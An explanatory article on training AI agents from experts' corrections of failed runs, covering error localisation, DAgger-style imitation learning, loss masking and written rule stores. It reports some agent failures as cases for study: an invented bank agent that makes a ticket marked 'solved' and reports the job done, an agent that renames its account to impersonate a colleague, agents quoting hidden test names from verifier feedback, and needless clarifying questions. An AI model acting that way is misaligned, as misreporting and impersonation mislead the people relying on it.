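# Human expert correction of failed agent trajectories as a training signal

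## What is a failed trajectory, and what can an expert's correction contain?

In human expert correction, a person who knows the work reviews an AI agent's failed attempt at a task and supplies information about how the task should have gone, which developers use to improve the agent's later performance. The survey *Work Agents* (2026) distinguishes four signals from which agents for office work can learn: demonstrations of a task done well, rewards that depend on what the agent's actions achieved, a teacher's guidance on decisions the agent actually faced, and information that accumulates over earlier attempts. An expert's correction can serve as either of the last two.

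An agent is a language model that carries out a task in several steps, using tools such as a database or a web browser and reading their results. In each cycle, the model receives an observation, reasons about it, takes an action and receives a new observation (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026, *A Comprehensive Survey on Agent Skills*). A trajectory is the full record of one attempt at the task. According to *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury, 2026), each step in a trajectory contains the agent's reasoning, the action it proposed, the action it took and what the environment returned. The paper recommends that organisations keep all of this because many failures don't show in the final answer.

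A trajectory fails when its result does not meet the requirements of the task. An outcome verdict records only whether the trajectory failed or succeeded, and a verifier is an automatic test that produces this verdict. For code, the verifier is usually a set of unit tests. *Learning on the Job* (Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem, 2026) used a banking benchmark whose verifier checks whether the bank's database at the end of the run matches the correct final state, so the verdict is a single bit.

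### A refund in the wrong order

In an invented example, a bank's agent takes twelve steps to handle a customer's complaint about a disputed charge of $84. At step 2 it searches for the customer under a misspelt surname and finds nobody, but at step 3 it searches by account number and finds the right person. At step 4 it confirms that the charge was wrong, and at step 5 it issues the refund. Then it checks the balance, updates the notes and writes to the customer. At step 11 it tries to close the ticket for the case, but it never opened one. It creates a ticket with the status "solved" and at step 12 reports the job done. The customer received the right amount, but the case fails because the bank requires an open ticket before any refund on a disputed charge.

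An expert who reviews this run can supply six different things.

| What the expert supplies | In the refund case | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| A verdict | "This case failed." | Everything about the cause |
| The location of the first decisive error | "It went wrong at step 5." | What the agent should have done there |
| A replacement action | "At step 5, open a ticket." | The rest of the run, and why the order matters |
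| A takeover that finishes the task | After step 5 a supervisor takes control, reverses the refund, opens a ticket, refunds again and closes the ticket. | Which of the supervisor's steps repaired the error and which were routine |
| A full solution afterwards | The complete list of correct actions, from finding the customer to closing the ticket | Which difference from the failed run caused the failure |
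| A rule with its reason and scope | "Open a ticket before refunding a disputed charge, because auditors match every refund to an earlier ticket. This does not cover fees that the bank reverses on its own initiative." | Whether the next case falls within the scope |

Strictly speaking, a verdict is not a correction, because a correction contains more than the fact that the trajectory failed. The other five do contain more, but they can't be ranked on a single scale.

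A takeover contains more actions than a replacement but can be harder to learn from. In *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents*, Guo, Arangarajan and colleagues (2026) recorded 400 web tasks that 20 people carried out with an agent. The participants stepped in to correct errors, but also to enforce preferences they had never stated, such as a brand of toothpaste, and to get past captchas and menus that the agent could not operate. Some made a short fix and handed control back, while others came in late and finished the task themselves. A training method that treats every human action in such a record as evidence of a mistake will be wrong about many of them.

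An agent given the full solution still has to work out which differences from its own attempt mattered. Tablan and colleagues gave their agent the verified sequence of actions once, after each failed attempt, and found it worth adding an automatic comparison of that sequence with what the agent had done, so that the agent did not have to guess.

Of the six, only the rule applies directly to other cases, and much of its usefulness depends on its scope. The invented bank example closely resembles tasks in ThinkingBox, a benchmark of insurance and consulting workflows used in *After the Fix* (Zhang and Lin, 2026). The agent in these tasks must open a ticket, act, and then close the ticket. In one task, the agent correctly rejected a customer's request but still failed because it created a ticket that was already solved. Zhang and Lin propose that a stored correction should keep together what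 changed, the requirement that justified the change, and the inputs on which it depended. Without the last two, the bank's agent cannot tell whether a reversed overdraft fee also needs a ticket.

### Finding the step that mattered

The mistake at step 5 is easy to find in a twelve-step run with an obvious rule. Real runs are longer, and the visible symptom can come long after the cause. Huo and colleagues give the example of a wrong decision at step 7 that shows only at step 50. In *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2026), ten graduate researchers marked the root cause in 619 failed runs of agents operating a desktop computer, on tasks that took more than 60 steps on average. Over four fifths of the root causes were mistakes of perception, planning or stopping at the wrong moment, and these produced no error message. They had no visible effect for a median of 17 steps,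 and 60% became visible only at the end of the run.

In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) describe a run in which the agent had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where some code was. It renamed its own chat account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and spent the remaining 81 turns waiting for a reply. They also had a language model, Claude, annotate 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. According to its labels, the median fault entered 18% of the way through the run, and 72% of the runs contained evidence against the error before the failure. In most of those, no agent acted on the evidence.

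A reviewer should therefore look early, although many early errors do no harm, like the misspelt surname at step 2. In *When to Intervene?*, Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026) collected 1,403 errors from 1,259 runs on web and desktop tasks. Two language models proposed the labels, and three researchers checked every one. The agents corrected 725 of the errors without help, typically within two or three steps. The newer of the study's two Claude models recovered from 66% of its errors on desktop tasks, compared with 46% for the older one. None of the models in the study is current, so the share of harmless errors may well be larger now. An expert who marks the first error in a trajectory will often mark one that needed no correction.

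*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin et al., 2025) formally defines a decisive error. Let Z(τ) be 1 if trajectory τ fails and 0 if it succeeds. For a failed trajectory τ, let τ′ be the trajectory that results from replacing the mistaken action at step t with a correct one, keeping everything before t, and adjusting the later actions so that they are correct too. The error at t is decisive if Z(τ) = 1 and Z(τ′) = 0. If several errors qualify, the earliest is the decisive one.

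The adjustment of later actions is awkward because, taken literally, it makes the misspelt surname in step 2 decisive. If step 2 and everything after it are corrected, the case succeeds. Annotators therefore have to judge which mistake actually caused the failure. Hu and colleagues avoid this problem by defining the root cause as the first wrong action that the agent never reverses, provided the task could still be solved just before it. Under this definition, the root cause is step 5, not step 2. Similarly, the guidelines for coding agents in *TrajAudit* (2026) don't count exploring a wrong hypothesis as an error until the agent settles on it.

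Other definitions pick other steps. Wang and colleagues look for the origin, the earliest point at which the agent's state went wrong in a way that led to the failure. If the agent's reasoning at step 4 already contained the plan "refund now, paperwork later", the origin is step 4. In 37 of the 88 runs where they could compare, their origin came before the step that human annotators had marked as decisive, though this doesn't necessarily mean that either was wrong. *Mechanistic Attention Guidance for Agent Memory Refinement* (2026) uses a prompt to have a model find the first departure from a reference run. If the reference run searches by account number straight away, that method picks step 2, which was harmless. The "first errors" identified in different experiments are therefore not always comparable.

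Even with a fixed definition, labelling is slow and annotators disagree. Zhang, Yin and their co-authors had three experts in AI agents label 184 failures, which took about 84 hours in total, or close to half an hour each. Depending on the annotator, 15% to 30% of the labels were uncertain. Annotators can disagree even on simple material. In *VeriLA*, Sung, Kim and Zhang (2025) collected three judgements from crowd workers on whether an agent had failed at each small piece of school arithmetic, and found only moderate agreement (a Fleiss' kappa of 0.41, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). They discarded about half of the labels.

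Hu and colleagues placed agents in the middle of failed runs and gave them either no hint, a warning that an earlier error existed, or the exact step, application and type of error recorded by human annotators. The exact location raised the recovery rate by up to 20 percentage points, and the warning alone achieved about a third of that gain. Still, more than half of the runs by the strongest models failed even when the agent was given the exact location. Wang and colleagues offer a likely reason. In 56 of their 95 runs, the fault lay in a plan or policy, so an agent sent back to the moment before the error would have repeated it. Such an agent also needs the replacement action or the rule.

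### Where the lesson goes

Developers can keep the lesson from an expert's correction in the model's weights or in text outside the model. The weights are the numbers that determine the model's output, and further training (fine-tuning) changes them. A memory store is a collection of text kept outside the model that the agent can search in later tasks. The one Tablan and colleagues used holds short rules, each with a title and the question a future agent might submit when it needs the rule. A skill is a larger package for a type of task. In their survey of skills, Zhou and colleagues define one as a main document of instructions, supporting resources such as templates or scripts, and the conditions under which the agent should use it.

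Storing a correction as text is easier at first than training it into the model's weights. Tablan and colleagues note that changing the weights requires training infrastructure and a new round of evaluation and safety testing each time, and may cause the model to lose abilities it had before. Adding the ticket rule to a memory store requires no training. But the agent must then find and read the rule in every relevant task, whereas a correction trained into the weights needs no lookup.

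A correction stored as text is also easier to undo. If the bank drops its ticket requirement, someone can delete the rule. To remove the same lesson from the weights, the developers can train again or go back to an earlier copy of the model, which also discards whatever else it learned in that round. An auditor can read a written rule, but has to test a model's behaviour to find out whether it has absorbed one. Different models can also use the same text. When Tablan and colleagues let two models read the stores that each had built, both solved more tasks than they had without any memory.

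An agent may not follow an instruction even when the text is readable, though. Zhang and Lin report two cases in which the agent left a ticket's type field empty despite a written instruction to set it. It filled in the field when it also had a record of the actions from an earlier successful run.

### Who made the correction

An expert here is a human with professional knowledge of the task. Experiments often use a substitute. An expert model is a stronger language model that supplies the correction. A simulated corrector is a program, a model or a benchmark's answer key that stands in for the human. All three can produce the same sentence about the ticket, and papers do not always distinguish between them.

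*Targeting Pivotal Decisions for Credit Assignment in Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses "EXPERT" to label a successful run from the same batch of attempts as the failed ones, and a language model, rather than a person, chooses which part of that run deserves extra credit. *The Agent's First Day* (2026) reports that human guidance raised an agent's average score on hard workplace tasks from 0.24 to 0.83. The researchers wrote this guidance for the tasks as tiers of hints that revealed progressively more. In *Learning on the Job*, the corrections come from the benchmark's answer key. In *After the Fix*, they come from simulated users who have private access to the differences between the agent's result and the required one, and who describe those differences in ordinary customer language.

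These substitutes make experiments cheap and repeatable, and they suit some questions well. Tablan and colleagues wanted to know whether an agent can learn from a correct solution, and using an answer key let them test this without human mistakes affecting the result. They acknowledge that real feedback can be late, missing or wrong. A gain measured with an answer key is evidence about accurate corrections that always arrive, which a busy claims handler may not provide.

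Models that simulate people also introduce distortions. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 31 simulators with 451 people who played the customer in 165 customer-service tasks. The simulated customers were too cooperative, gave complete information at the start, and rated the agents too favourably. When an agent made an error, they quietly changed course where people pushed back. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) found that an agent's success rate varied by up to 9 percentage points depending on which model played the customer. Both studies concern customers, not experts reviewing failures, so they are only indirect evidence about corrections. The first is still relevant because correctors mostly push back on errors, and the simulators did not reproduce that behaviour well.

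The bias can also work against the method. An answer key always lists the correct actions, but it usually doesn't include the reasons for them. In the refund example, it would list "open ticket" before "issue refund" without showing whether the order matters for every refund or only for disputed charges. A clerk who has been through an audit could explain that in a sentence.

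## How are corrections trained into a model's weights?

Behaviour cloning, the simplest kind of imitation learning, trains an expert's knowledge into a model without using corrections. Developers collect runs in which the expert did the task properly, and train the model to predict each of the expert's actions from everything that came before it. In the refund example, the bank would train the model on a few thousand cases in which experienced clerks opened a ticket, refunded the charge and closed the ticket.

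But none of those clerks ever refunds first, so the records contain no case with a refund and no ticket. An agent that makes this mistake at step 5 has no example of what to do next. It is then more likely to make a second mistake, which puts it in a situation even less like those in the records. In the example, the agent went on to mishandle the ticket as well.

### How fast mistakes can compound

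Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, give two bounds on the damage. Suppose a task has T steps and each step costs between 0 and 1, where 1 is a full mistake. Write J(π) for the expected total cost of a run by the agent π, and J(π*) for the expert's. Let ε be the probability that the agent chooses differently from the expert in a situation taken from the expert's own runs. Then, by a result that Ross and Bagnell had proved earlier,

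J(π) ≤ J(π*) + T²ε

At each of T steps, the agent has a probability of about ε of making its first mistake, after which it may get every remaining step wrong. The expected number of mistakes can therefore grow in proportion to εT², and on some tasks it does.

The second bound applies to an agent that has learned to act well in the situations it reaches itself. Here ε is its error rate in those situations, and u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over straight afterwards:

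J(π) ≤ J(π*) + uTε

The proof replaces the agent with the expert one step at a time. Each replacement saves at most u, and only in the fraction ε of cases where the two would act differently.

For a 50-step task with ε = 0.01 and u = 1, the worst case is 50² × 0.01 = 25 extra mistakes under the first bound and 1 × 50 × 0.01 = 0.5 under the second. Lyu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Student-Centered Distillation Narrows the Agentic Gap Between Small and Large LLMs*, count only the steps that remain after the first mistake, which lowers the first figure from 25 to 12.25. The comparison slightly overstates the second bound's advantage, because a 1% error rate is harder to reach in an agent's own messy runs than in an expert's.

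The second bound depends on u, which is small if, for example, a supervisor can reverse a wrong refund in a few steps. If the agent has wired the money to a fraudster, nothing the expert does later will help, so u can be as large as T and the second bound is also 25. The theoretical case for training on an agent's own mistakes is therefore strongest when the mistakes can be repaired.

### DAgger and human takeovers

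Ross and colleagues designed an algorithm, DAgger (short for dataset aggregation), that achieves a guarantee of the second kind:

1. The expert performs the task, and the developers train a first agent on those runs.
2. This agent attempts the task, mistakes included.
3. For every situation the agent reached, the expert states what the right action would have been.
4. The developers add these answers to everything collected so far and train a new agent on the whole pool.
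5. They repeat steps 2 to 4, and keep whichever agent does best on validation tasks.

In the early rounds, the expert can also take some of the actions, so that a weak agent doesn't reach situations that a better one would never encounter. The guarantee requires a number of rounds roughly proportional to uT, and it ensures only that one agent in the series is good. Ross and colleagues tested the method on a racing game, where a human supplied the steering corrections, and on Super Mario Bros., where a planning program supplied the corrections.

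*HG-DAgger* (Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues, 2018) points out that step 3 works poorly with human experts because they have to say what to do without being fully in control. A person who turns a steering wheel while the car does something else perceives a lag and gives worse guidance, and on a real road this is also dangerous. In the paper's human-gated variant, the person watches, takes over when it seems necessary and then hands control back. The person's actions during these takeovers become the new training data. This variant did better than both DAgger and behaviour cloning at simulated and real driving.

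Lag is less of a problem for a bank's agent, which can wait for an answer. The amount of labeling is a bigger problem, because under the original algorithm a supervisor would have to label all twelve steps of the refund case to correct one. A takeover avoids this, but the result then depends on the supervisor noticing the right moment to step in.

### Do demonstrations really fall that far short?

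Foster, Block and Misra (2024) dispute the size of the gap in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*. The T²ε bound still holds for any given ε, but ε depends on how the agent was taught. They proved that behaviour cloning with the logarithmic loss, which language models already use in training, learns more from long runs than the older analysis assumed. Their analysis looks at whether the agent departs from the expert over a whole run, instead of adding up the errors step by step. With n demonstrated runs and a set Π of candidate policies, the agent's shortfall relative to the expert grows like T·log|Π|/n, compared with T²·log|Π|/n in the older analysis. Ignoring constants, a 50-step task therefore needs a fiftieth of the demonstrations for the same guarantee. They also proved that no interactive method can improve on this without further assumptions. In their experiments with a simulated walking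 robot and an Atari game, the shortfall did not grow with task length.

The linear result assumes that the agent uses the same weights at every step, as language models do, and that the expert always acts the same way in the same situation. If the expert's actions vary, the quadratic growth can return. The result also assumes that the agent can represent the expert's behaviour exactly. This is doubtful for a small model imitating a large one, and more doubtful for a model imitating a person who relies on knowledge the model lacks, such as a clerk who remembers last year's audit. According to *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (2025), errors can compound again when the agent cannot represent the expert exactly, and efficient algorithms can reduce this compounding only to a limited extent.

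Foster and colleagues compare methods by counting whole runs, but a supervisor who corrects one step of a 60-step run does much less work than one who performs all 60. *Interactive and Hybrid Imitation Learning* (2024) instead counts each labelled situation, and proves that on this measure interactive correction can beat behaviour cloning when mistakes are easy to recover from. This comparison seems more relevant for human experts, whose time is the main expense.

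So theory leaves the question open for language-model agents, but in practice they do drift. In *Imitation Learning for Multi-turn LM Agents via On-policy Expert Corrections*, Lauffer, Deng and colleagues (2025) ran two coding agents on ten problems, along with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the expert model the agents had learned to imitate. They turned the history of each run into a vector at every turn and measured the distance between the agents' vectors and the expert's. The distance dipped until about turn 10, climbed steeply until turn 30 and then kept rising. The later part of a run therefore looks less and less like anything in the training data, although the agent isn't necessarily making errors, since it can take a different route to a good answer.

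### The refund as a training record

Suppose a supervisor at the bank takes over after step 5 and puts the case right. To train on this, the developers need to decide which parts of the record the model should learn to produce. They do this with a weight on each action:

loss = −Σ wₜ · log π(aₜ | hₜ)

Here aₜ is the action at step t, hₜ is everything before it, and π(aₜ | hₜ) is the probability the model gives to that action. Training lowers the loss by raising these probabilities. The model learns to imitate steps with weight 1. Steps with weight 0 have their loss masked, so they remain in the context but the model is not trained to reproduce them.

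| Part of the record | Who produced it | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Steps 1–4: find the customer, confirm the charge was wrong | Agent | 0 |
| Step 5: issue the refund | Agent | 0 |
| Reverse the refund | Supervisor | 1 |
| Open a ticket | Supervisor | 1 |
| Refund again and close the ticket | Supervisor | 1 |
| Replies from the bank's systems throughout | Environment | 0 |

From this record the agent learns to recover from the error but learns little about avoiding it, because training does not directly raise or lower the probability of a masked step. To teach avoidance, the developers need a second record that stops after step 4 and continues with "open a ticket" at weight 1. Raising the probability of that action at that point lowers the combined probability of the alternatives.

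A preference pair does this more directly. It consists of one shared history, here steps 1 to 4, and two continuations, "open a ticket", which is preferred, and "issue the refund", which is not. Training then raises the probability of the first relative to the second, given that history. The history matters because issuing the refund is the right action once a ticket is open, and a method that penalized refunds regardless of the earlier steps would discourage them even then.

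Masking the agent's own steps before each expert takeover, so that the model isn't trained on them, can make a large difference. Lauffer and colleagues tested this on a model with 32 billion parameters that initially solved 31.2% of the test problems. After training, it solved 40% with those steps masked but 31.8% without masking, so training on the agent's steps cancelled nearly all the benefit of training on the expert's. Masking made no difference in a model with 7 billion parameters.

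It is harder to know which steps should get a zero. *SWE-Lego* (2026) uses a simple text search to find error messages from the terminal and masks the agent's response that triggered each one, unless the agent caused the error on purpose by running tests or reproducing a bug. This masking added over 2 points. The search would miss the refund, which the bank's system accepted without an error message, and most of the root causes that Hu and colleagues studied.

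In *Step Rejection Fine-Tuning*, Slinko, Zavidnyi and colleagues (2026) kept the failed runs that the usual method discards. They had a language model judge every step, masked the steps it considered wrong, and trained on the rest. On SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software issues where unit tests decide whether the agent's fix works, their method gained 3.7 points, reaching 32.2%, while the usual method gained 2.4. The judge located errors but never supplied replacement actions, so the extra 1.3 points roughly indicate how much location alone helps in this form of training.

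A step's weight can also lie between 0 and 1. In *JudgeMix*, Hsieh, Hu and colleagues (2026) let the agent propose each action and brought in an expert model only when a judge, typically the same expert model, rejected the proposal. They then trained the agent on the expert model's action at every step, but with a lower weight wherever the agent's own proposal had been acceptable. For example, if the agent searches by account number where the expert would search by surname, the agent's choice doesn't need correcting. They also carried out some of the rejected actions and recorded how the expert model recovered. On two benchmarks of app and office tasks, this method beat training on expert demonstrations by up to 8 and 10 points.

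### Expert models as teachers of coding agents

In *Training Robust Multi-Turn LM Agents with On-Policy Expert Corrections*, Lauffer gives two reasons why the original DAgger is awkward for language-model agents. First, an expert that supplies only one action at a time never finishes the task, so no unit test can check its work. Second, the expert model has to reprocess the whole history for each answer, which takes a lot of compute.

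Lauffer and colleagues let the agent start a task, then had an expert model take over at a random turn between 0 and 30 and finish it. They kept the run only if the fix passed all the tests, and trained the agent on the expert model's part. The expert model was Claude 3.7 Sonnet for the larger agent and an open model with 32 billion parameters for the smaller one. The larger agent scored 36% on SWE-bench Verified after training on 3,000 full demonstrations. It scored 39% with 961 takeovers and 961 full demonstrations, and 40% with 961 takeovers and 2,000 full demonstrations.

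These takeovers are corrections only in a loose sense, because nobody had diagnosed an error and the expert model was not told that another model had written the earlier steps. The gain shows the value of good continuations from situations the agent actually reaches, which is the part of DAgger that matters most for the theory, but it doesn't measure the value of finding the mistake. A person who stepped in at the right moment and explained why might add more, but this experiment didn't test that.

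It also shows that verifiers can pass runs that make poor training data. In some runs that passed every test, the agent had repeated the same action three times in a row or read files more than twenty times in succession. These made up only 3.6% of the larger agent's training runs, but leaving them in lowered its score from 40% to 36.4%. A human reviewer would probably have rejected them quickly.

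Li, Qiang and colleagues (2026) stayed closer to the original DAgger algorithm in *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents*. At each turn, they chose at random whether the agent or the expert model acted, and they chose the expert model less often as training went on. The agent trained on the action the expert model would have taken at every turn, including the turns when the agent itself acted. The expert model was Qwen3-Coder with 30 billion parameters, and the agents had 4 and 8 billion. They compared this method with a version in which the expert model took over partway and finished the task, and with three standard methods.

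| Training method | 4B agent, SWE-bench Verified | 8B agent, SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.2% | 7.7% |
| GRPO (reinforcement learning from outcome verdicts) | 11.6% | 8.2% |
| Expert model's demonstrations | 22.9% | 23.4% |
| On-policy distillation (agent acts, then learns to match the expert model's probabilities) | 23.4% | 26.2% |
| Takeover partway through the run | 24.5% | 27.3% |
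| DAgger | 27.3% | 29.8% |

The smaller agent scored 27.3% with DAgger, against about 11% for both the untrained model and GRPO, but this comparison overstates what DAgger adds. Ordinary demonstrations had already brought the agent to 22.9%, so training on answers for situations the agent itself reached added 4.4 points. GRPO also trained on 293 tasks, while DAgger had 2,338 available. GRPO learns by comparing several attempts at the same task, so it learns nothing from a task when a weak agent fails every attempt. Its poor result here is therefore weak evidence about how it would work for agents that already succeed fairly often.

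If the expert were a person, the length of each takeover would matter a great deal. *A Few Teacher Steps Go a Long Way* (2026) measured this with expert models on question answering, a text-based household game and command-line tasks. On question answering, the gains levelled off after two or three expert steps. Short continuations beat the best result from full demonstrations on both question answering and command-line tasks, at an estimated 20% and 83% lower cost respectively. Stepping in only on runs the agent had failed gave similar accuracy on question answering and cost 30% less than stepping in on all of them. Correcting only failures, a few steps at a time, would suit a busy human expert, but the experiment used only models as experts.

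### Filtering out the expert model's own mistakes

Expert models make mistakes, and training on a wrong correction is worse than discarding the run. Lyu and colleagues' method, SCoRe, therefore adds a corrected run to the training data only if the run ends in success. A small agent first attempts the task alone. If it fails, an expert model with 72 billion parameters reads the whole run, finds the earliest error and replaces that single step. The agent then continues alone from the corrected step. If it makes another error, the expert model replaces that step too, up to five times.

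In the refund case, the expert model would replace step 5 with "open a ticket", and the agent would then refund the charge and close the ticket on its own. Success would be evidence that the correction was right and that the agent could use it. A demonstration doesn't provide this evidence, because an expert may solve the task in a way the agent can't.

However, the check applies to whole runs, so if the expert model also "corrected" the harmless misspelling at step 2, that correction would pass with the good one. The check also discards a right correction if the agent then fails for another reason, although Lyu and colleagues keep some of these hard cases for later. It also requires a way to tell success from failure, which is easy for a benchmark question and much harder for a legal memo.

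After imitation, the agent trains with reinforcement learning. It restarts just before its original error, so it has fewer steps left in which to go wrong, and it receives a large reward for solving the task by any route. If it fails, it receives a smaller reward for matching the expert model's correction, or a very small one for a well-formed action that differs from the original mistake. The agent can therefore find a better solution than the expert model's. Across 12 benchmarks, an agent with 7 billion parameters came close to the 72-billion-parameter expert model at using tools.

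### Corrections from people

Fewer experiments train on corrections from real humans. In *Memento No More* (Alakuijala, Gao and colleagues, 2025), people wrote hints, and training moved the hints into the weights. The agent, Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters, worked on ToolQA, which required finding answers in databases, and OfficeBench, a set of email, calendar and spreadsheet tasks.

In the first round, the agent learned to do without a long prompt of tool descriptions and general advice. The corrections came in the second and third. The researchers read the agent's runs, noted what kinds of mistakes it made, and wrote a short hint for each. They also described each mistake to a language model, which searched the runs for the steps where it occurred. At those steps they added the hint to the prompt, and the same agent produced a better action. Finally they trained the agent to give the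 improved response without seeing the hint:

π_new(a | s) ≈ π_old(a | s, hint)

Here, s is the run so far and a is the action, including the agent's reasoning. In the refund example, the hint might be "open a ticket before you refund a disputed charge", placed just before step 5.

Giving the agent a hint has a practical advantage over asking people for replacement actions. A training record for an agent usually includes reasoning as well as an action, and a clerk who types "open a ticket" supplies only the action. With a hint, the clerk writes only one sentence and the agent writes the reasoning in its own style. Training also uses the probabilities the hinted agent assigns to every possible next word, which contain more information than a single example of a good answer.

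After the first round, the agent solved 91.8% of the ToolQA test tasks and 82.8% of the OfficeBench ones. Two rounds of corrections raised these scores to 97.9% and 90.3%. This took only 32 corrective hints for ToolQA and 24 for OfficeBench, because each hint applied to every step with the same kind of mistake. The agent also improved on types of ToolQA questions that were missing from its training, and its scores on standard coding and mathematics tests did not fall.

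The researchers wrote the hints themselves. They knew how language models fail but were not specialists in office work. Many of the mistakes were technical, such as forgetting to print a value before using it. The experiment is good evidence that a few dozen human sentences can usefully change a model's weights. It is weaker evidence about what a claims handler or an accountant could teach, since their corrections would more often concern professional rules that the model had not encountered in training.

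Robotics researchers have more experience with having experts take control. In *π*0.6*, Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025) trained a robot at the company Physical Intelligence to fold laundry, assemble boxes and make espresso. Its model turns camera images and an instruction into movements. The robot practised mostly by itself, but in some runs an expert watched and took over by remote control when something went wrong.

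RECAP keeps the mistakes in the training data and labels them. A second model learns to predict how many steps remain until success, with a heavy penalty for failure. An action is labeled "Advantage: positive" if the prospects after it are better than predicted by more than a set threshold, and "Advantage: negative" otherwise. The robot's model trains on both kinds of action with the label as an input, and when deployed it always receives the positive label. In the bank example, the premature refund would stay in the data as an example of a bad action.

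Human corrections always count as positive, without this assessment. Amin and colleagues say this is reasonable if experts always provide good corrections, but admit elsewhere that even experts can't guarantee consistent quality. A clumsy takeover would therefore count as a good example in training. They also note that takeovers interrupt the robot and do little to improve finer qualities such as speed, so they use takeovers mainly to fix large mistakes and to get the robot past points where it would never find the solution alone.

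On some of the hardest tasks, RECAP more than doubled the number of jobs completed per hour and roughly halved the failure rate. One robot made espresso for 13 hours straight. These gains come from both solo practice and human corrections, so they can't be credited to the corrections alone.

### Corrections the agent cannot follow

A correct correction can still teach the agent badly if it depends on information the agent can't see. *Better than Your Teacher* (2024) studies this problem with LEAP, a method in which the expert model correcting the agent has access to privileged information, such as the hidden state of a game. If the agent has to find a mug in a house, an expert that knows where the mug is will say "open the third drawer". Nothing the agent has observed points to that drawer, so the agent can learn only to guess, or to open third drawers in general. A useful correction would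 be to check the likely places in turn, which an expert without the privileged information might also have suggested.

The expert therefore has to use the information hidden from the agent to work out what went wrong, then recommend an action that makes sense given what the agent knows. *Better than Your Teacher* describes this as a balance, since corrections are weak if they use too little of this privileged information and the agent can't carry them out if they use too much. When the balance was right, agents that began from imitation improved from 65.7% to 91.8% on the household game ALFWorld and from 29.4% to 61.8% on WebShop, a simulated online shop. An agent also improved from 65.7% to 82.1% on ALFWorld when its teacher was a copy of itself with the privileged information, so what the teacher knew seems to have mattered a good deal, whether or not it was the stronger model.

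Hints can cause the same problem. *SPROUT* (2026), a method for training coding agents, derives its corrections from a hidden verifier's feedback. When the agent received this guidance as a message, it often recited it, quoted the names of tests it should not have known about, or cited the message to justify later actions. Once the developers removed the message for training, those remarks had no visible cause. *SPROUT* instead writes the guidance as one of the agent's own steps, with brief reasoning and real tool calls, and trains on that step like any other. Alakuijala and colleagues also remove their hints before training, but their hints were general advice, so the agent had less to quote.

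Human experts nearly always know things that the agent doesn't. A supervisor may reject a refund because a colleague mentioned that the customer is under investigation. If the record shows only "refuse the refund", the agent will learn to link the refusal to something it can see, which might be the customer's surname or the size of the claim. Before this correction can be used for training, someone has to turn it into a step the agent could have taken, such as checking the account for a fraud flag. If no such flag exists, the bank has to change what the agent can look up, because training can't supply the missing fact.

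### Using interventions to look inside the model

These methods all use a correction as an example of better behaviour. *Human Interventions as Labels* (Zavattari, Tommasi and Prencipe, 2026) instead uses it to mark the moment when something inside the model went wrong. The paper studies one small failure, in which a user asks the agent to "ship the draft addressed to Sam" and the agent asks which draft the user means, even though only one is addressed to Sam.

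Despite the title, a program made the interventions. It had information on which requests were ambiguous and intervened whenever the agent asked an unnecessary question. Human annotators judged a sample without seeing the program's decisions and agreed with them closely (kappa between 0.90 and 0.97).

The researchers compared the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes on the way to an answer, in cases where it asked needlessly and cases where it acted. They found a single direction in the activations that separated the two. To test whether this direction controlled the decision, they shifted the activations along it just before the model answered. In five families of models, this turned between 72% and 100% of the needless questions into actions, while shifts in random directions changed almost nothing. However, the shift had to be large. In four of the families, shifting the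 activations only as far as their typical value when the model acted turned just 12% to 20% of the needless questions into actions.

In those four families, the model had also correctly recognised that the request was clear, but it asked for clarification anyway. Training it to recognise ambiguity better, the obvious remedy, would therefore have targeted the wrong problem. An expert who reads only the transcript could not see this.

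The researchers then applied the change automatically, but only when the model detected a clear request and was about to ask a question. In three repeats with a small Qwen model, failures per 200 tasks fell from 91 to 24, 86 to 17, and 95 to 16. Instructing the model not to ask unnecessary questions increased failures each time.

Training the same fix into the weights was less successful. On the Qwen model, changing only the layers around the decision worked in all three repeats and beat ordinary imitation of the corrections. Imitation made the agent stop asking some questions it should have asked. On three other model families, the targeted change failed and imitation usually worked. On a fifth, the targeted change gave inconsistent results. The researchers wrote a rule in advance to predict which models would suit the targeted method, but both that rule and its replacement failed.

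The method also needs conditions that few workplaces can offer. Only five of thirteen candidate model families were usable, because a model had to make the mistake often but not always. The largest model had 14 billion parameters. Every task was paired with another that had identical wording but a different set of items, so that the researchers could separate the request from its context. A bank's log of corrected refunds contains no such pairs, and a bank that rents its model from another company can't inspect the activations.

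## How does a correction become a written rule that an agent can reuse?

A bank that can't train its model or look inside it can still write the lesson down and give the text to its agent. Without a written record, a correction lasts only as long as the conversation. *Guidance on capturing expert corrections to improve AI skills*, by the contributor alex ua, describes a typical case from Drupal, an open-source system for building websites. An agent gave a wrong account of how Drupal clears its cache, and a contributor corrected it. A week later somebody else asked the same question in a new session and got the same wrong answer. The guidance proposes that agents log each correction with the reasoning behind the mistake, classify the cause, repair the relevant skill and test the repaired skill. This is only a proposal, and it reports no results.

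*Self-Improving AI Coding Agents Through Accumulated Behavioral Rules* (Aggarwal and Farhady Ghalaty, 2026) describes a similar process done by hand at Microsoft. Engineers turned accepted code-review comments into rules in a file that every coding agent read at the start of a session. Over four weeks the file grew from 5 behavioural rules to 18, and the agents repeated none of nine earlier mistakes in 74 exposures. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the exposures include every session after each rule was added, whether or not the work gave the agent a chance to repeat the mistake, and the team had no comparison group without the rules. Only 7 of the 18 rules came from human reviewers, and the rest came from automated review tools, production errors and the team's own analysis.

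### The refund rule, stage by stage

Software that turns corrections into rules automatically has to detect a correction, decide whether it should persist, work out what the corrected run did differently, write the rule, reconcile it with existing rules and retrieve it at the right time.

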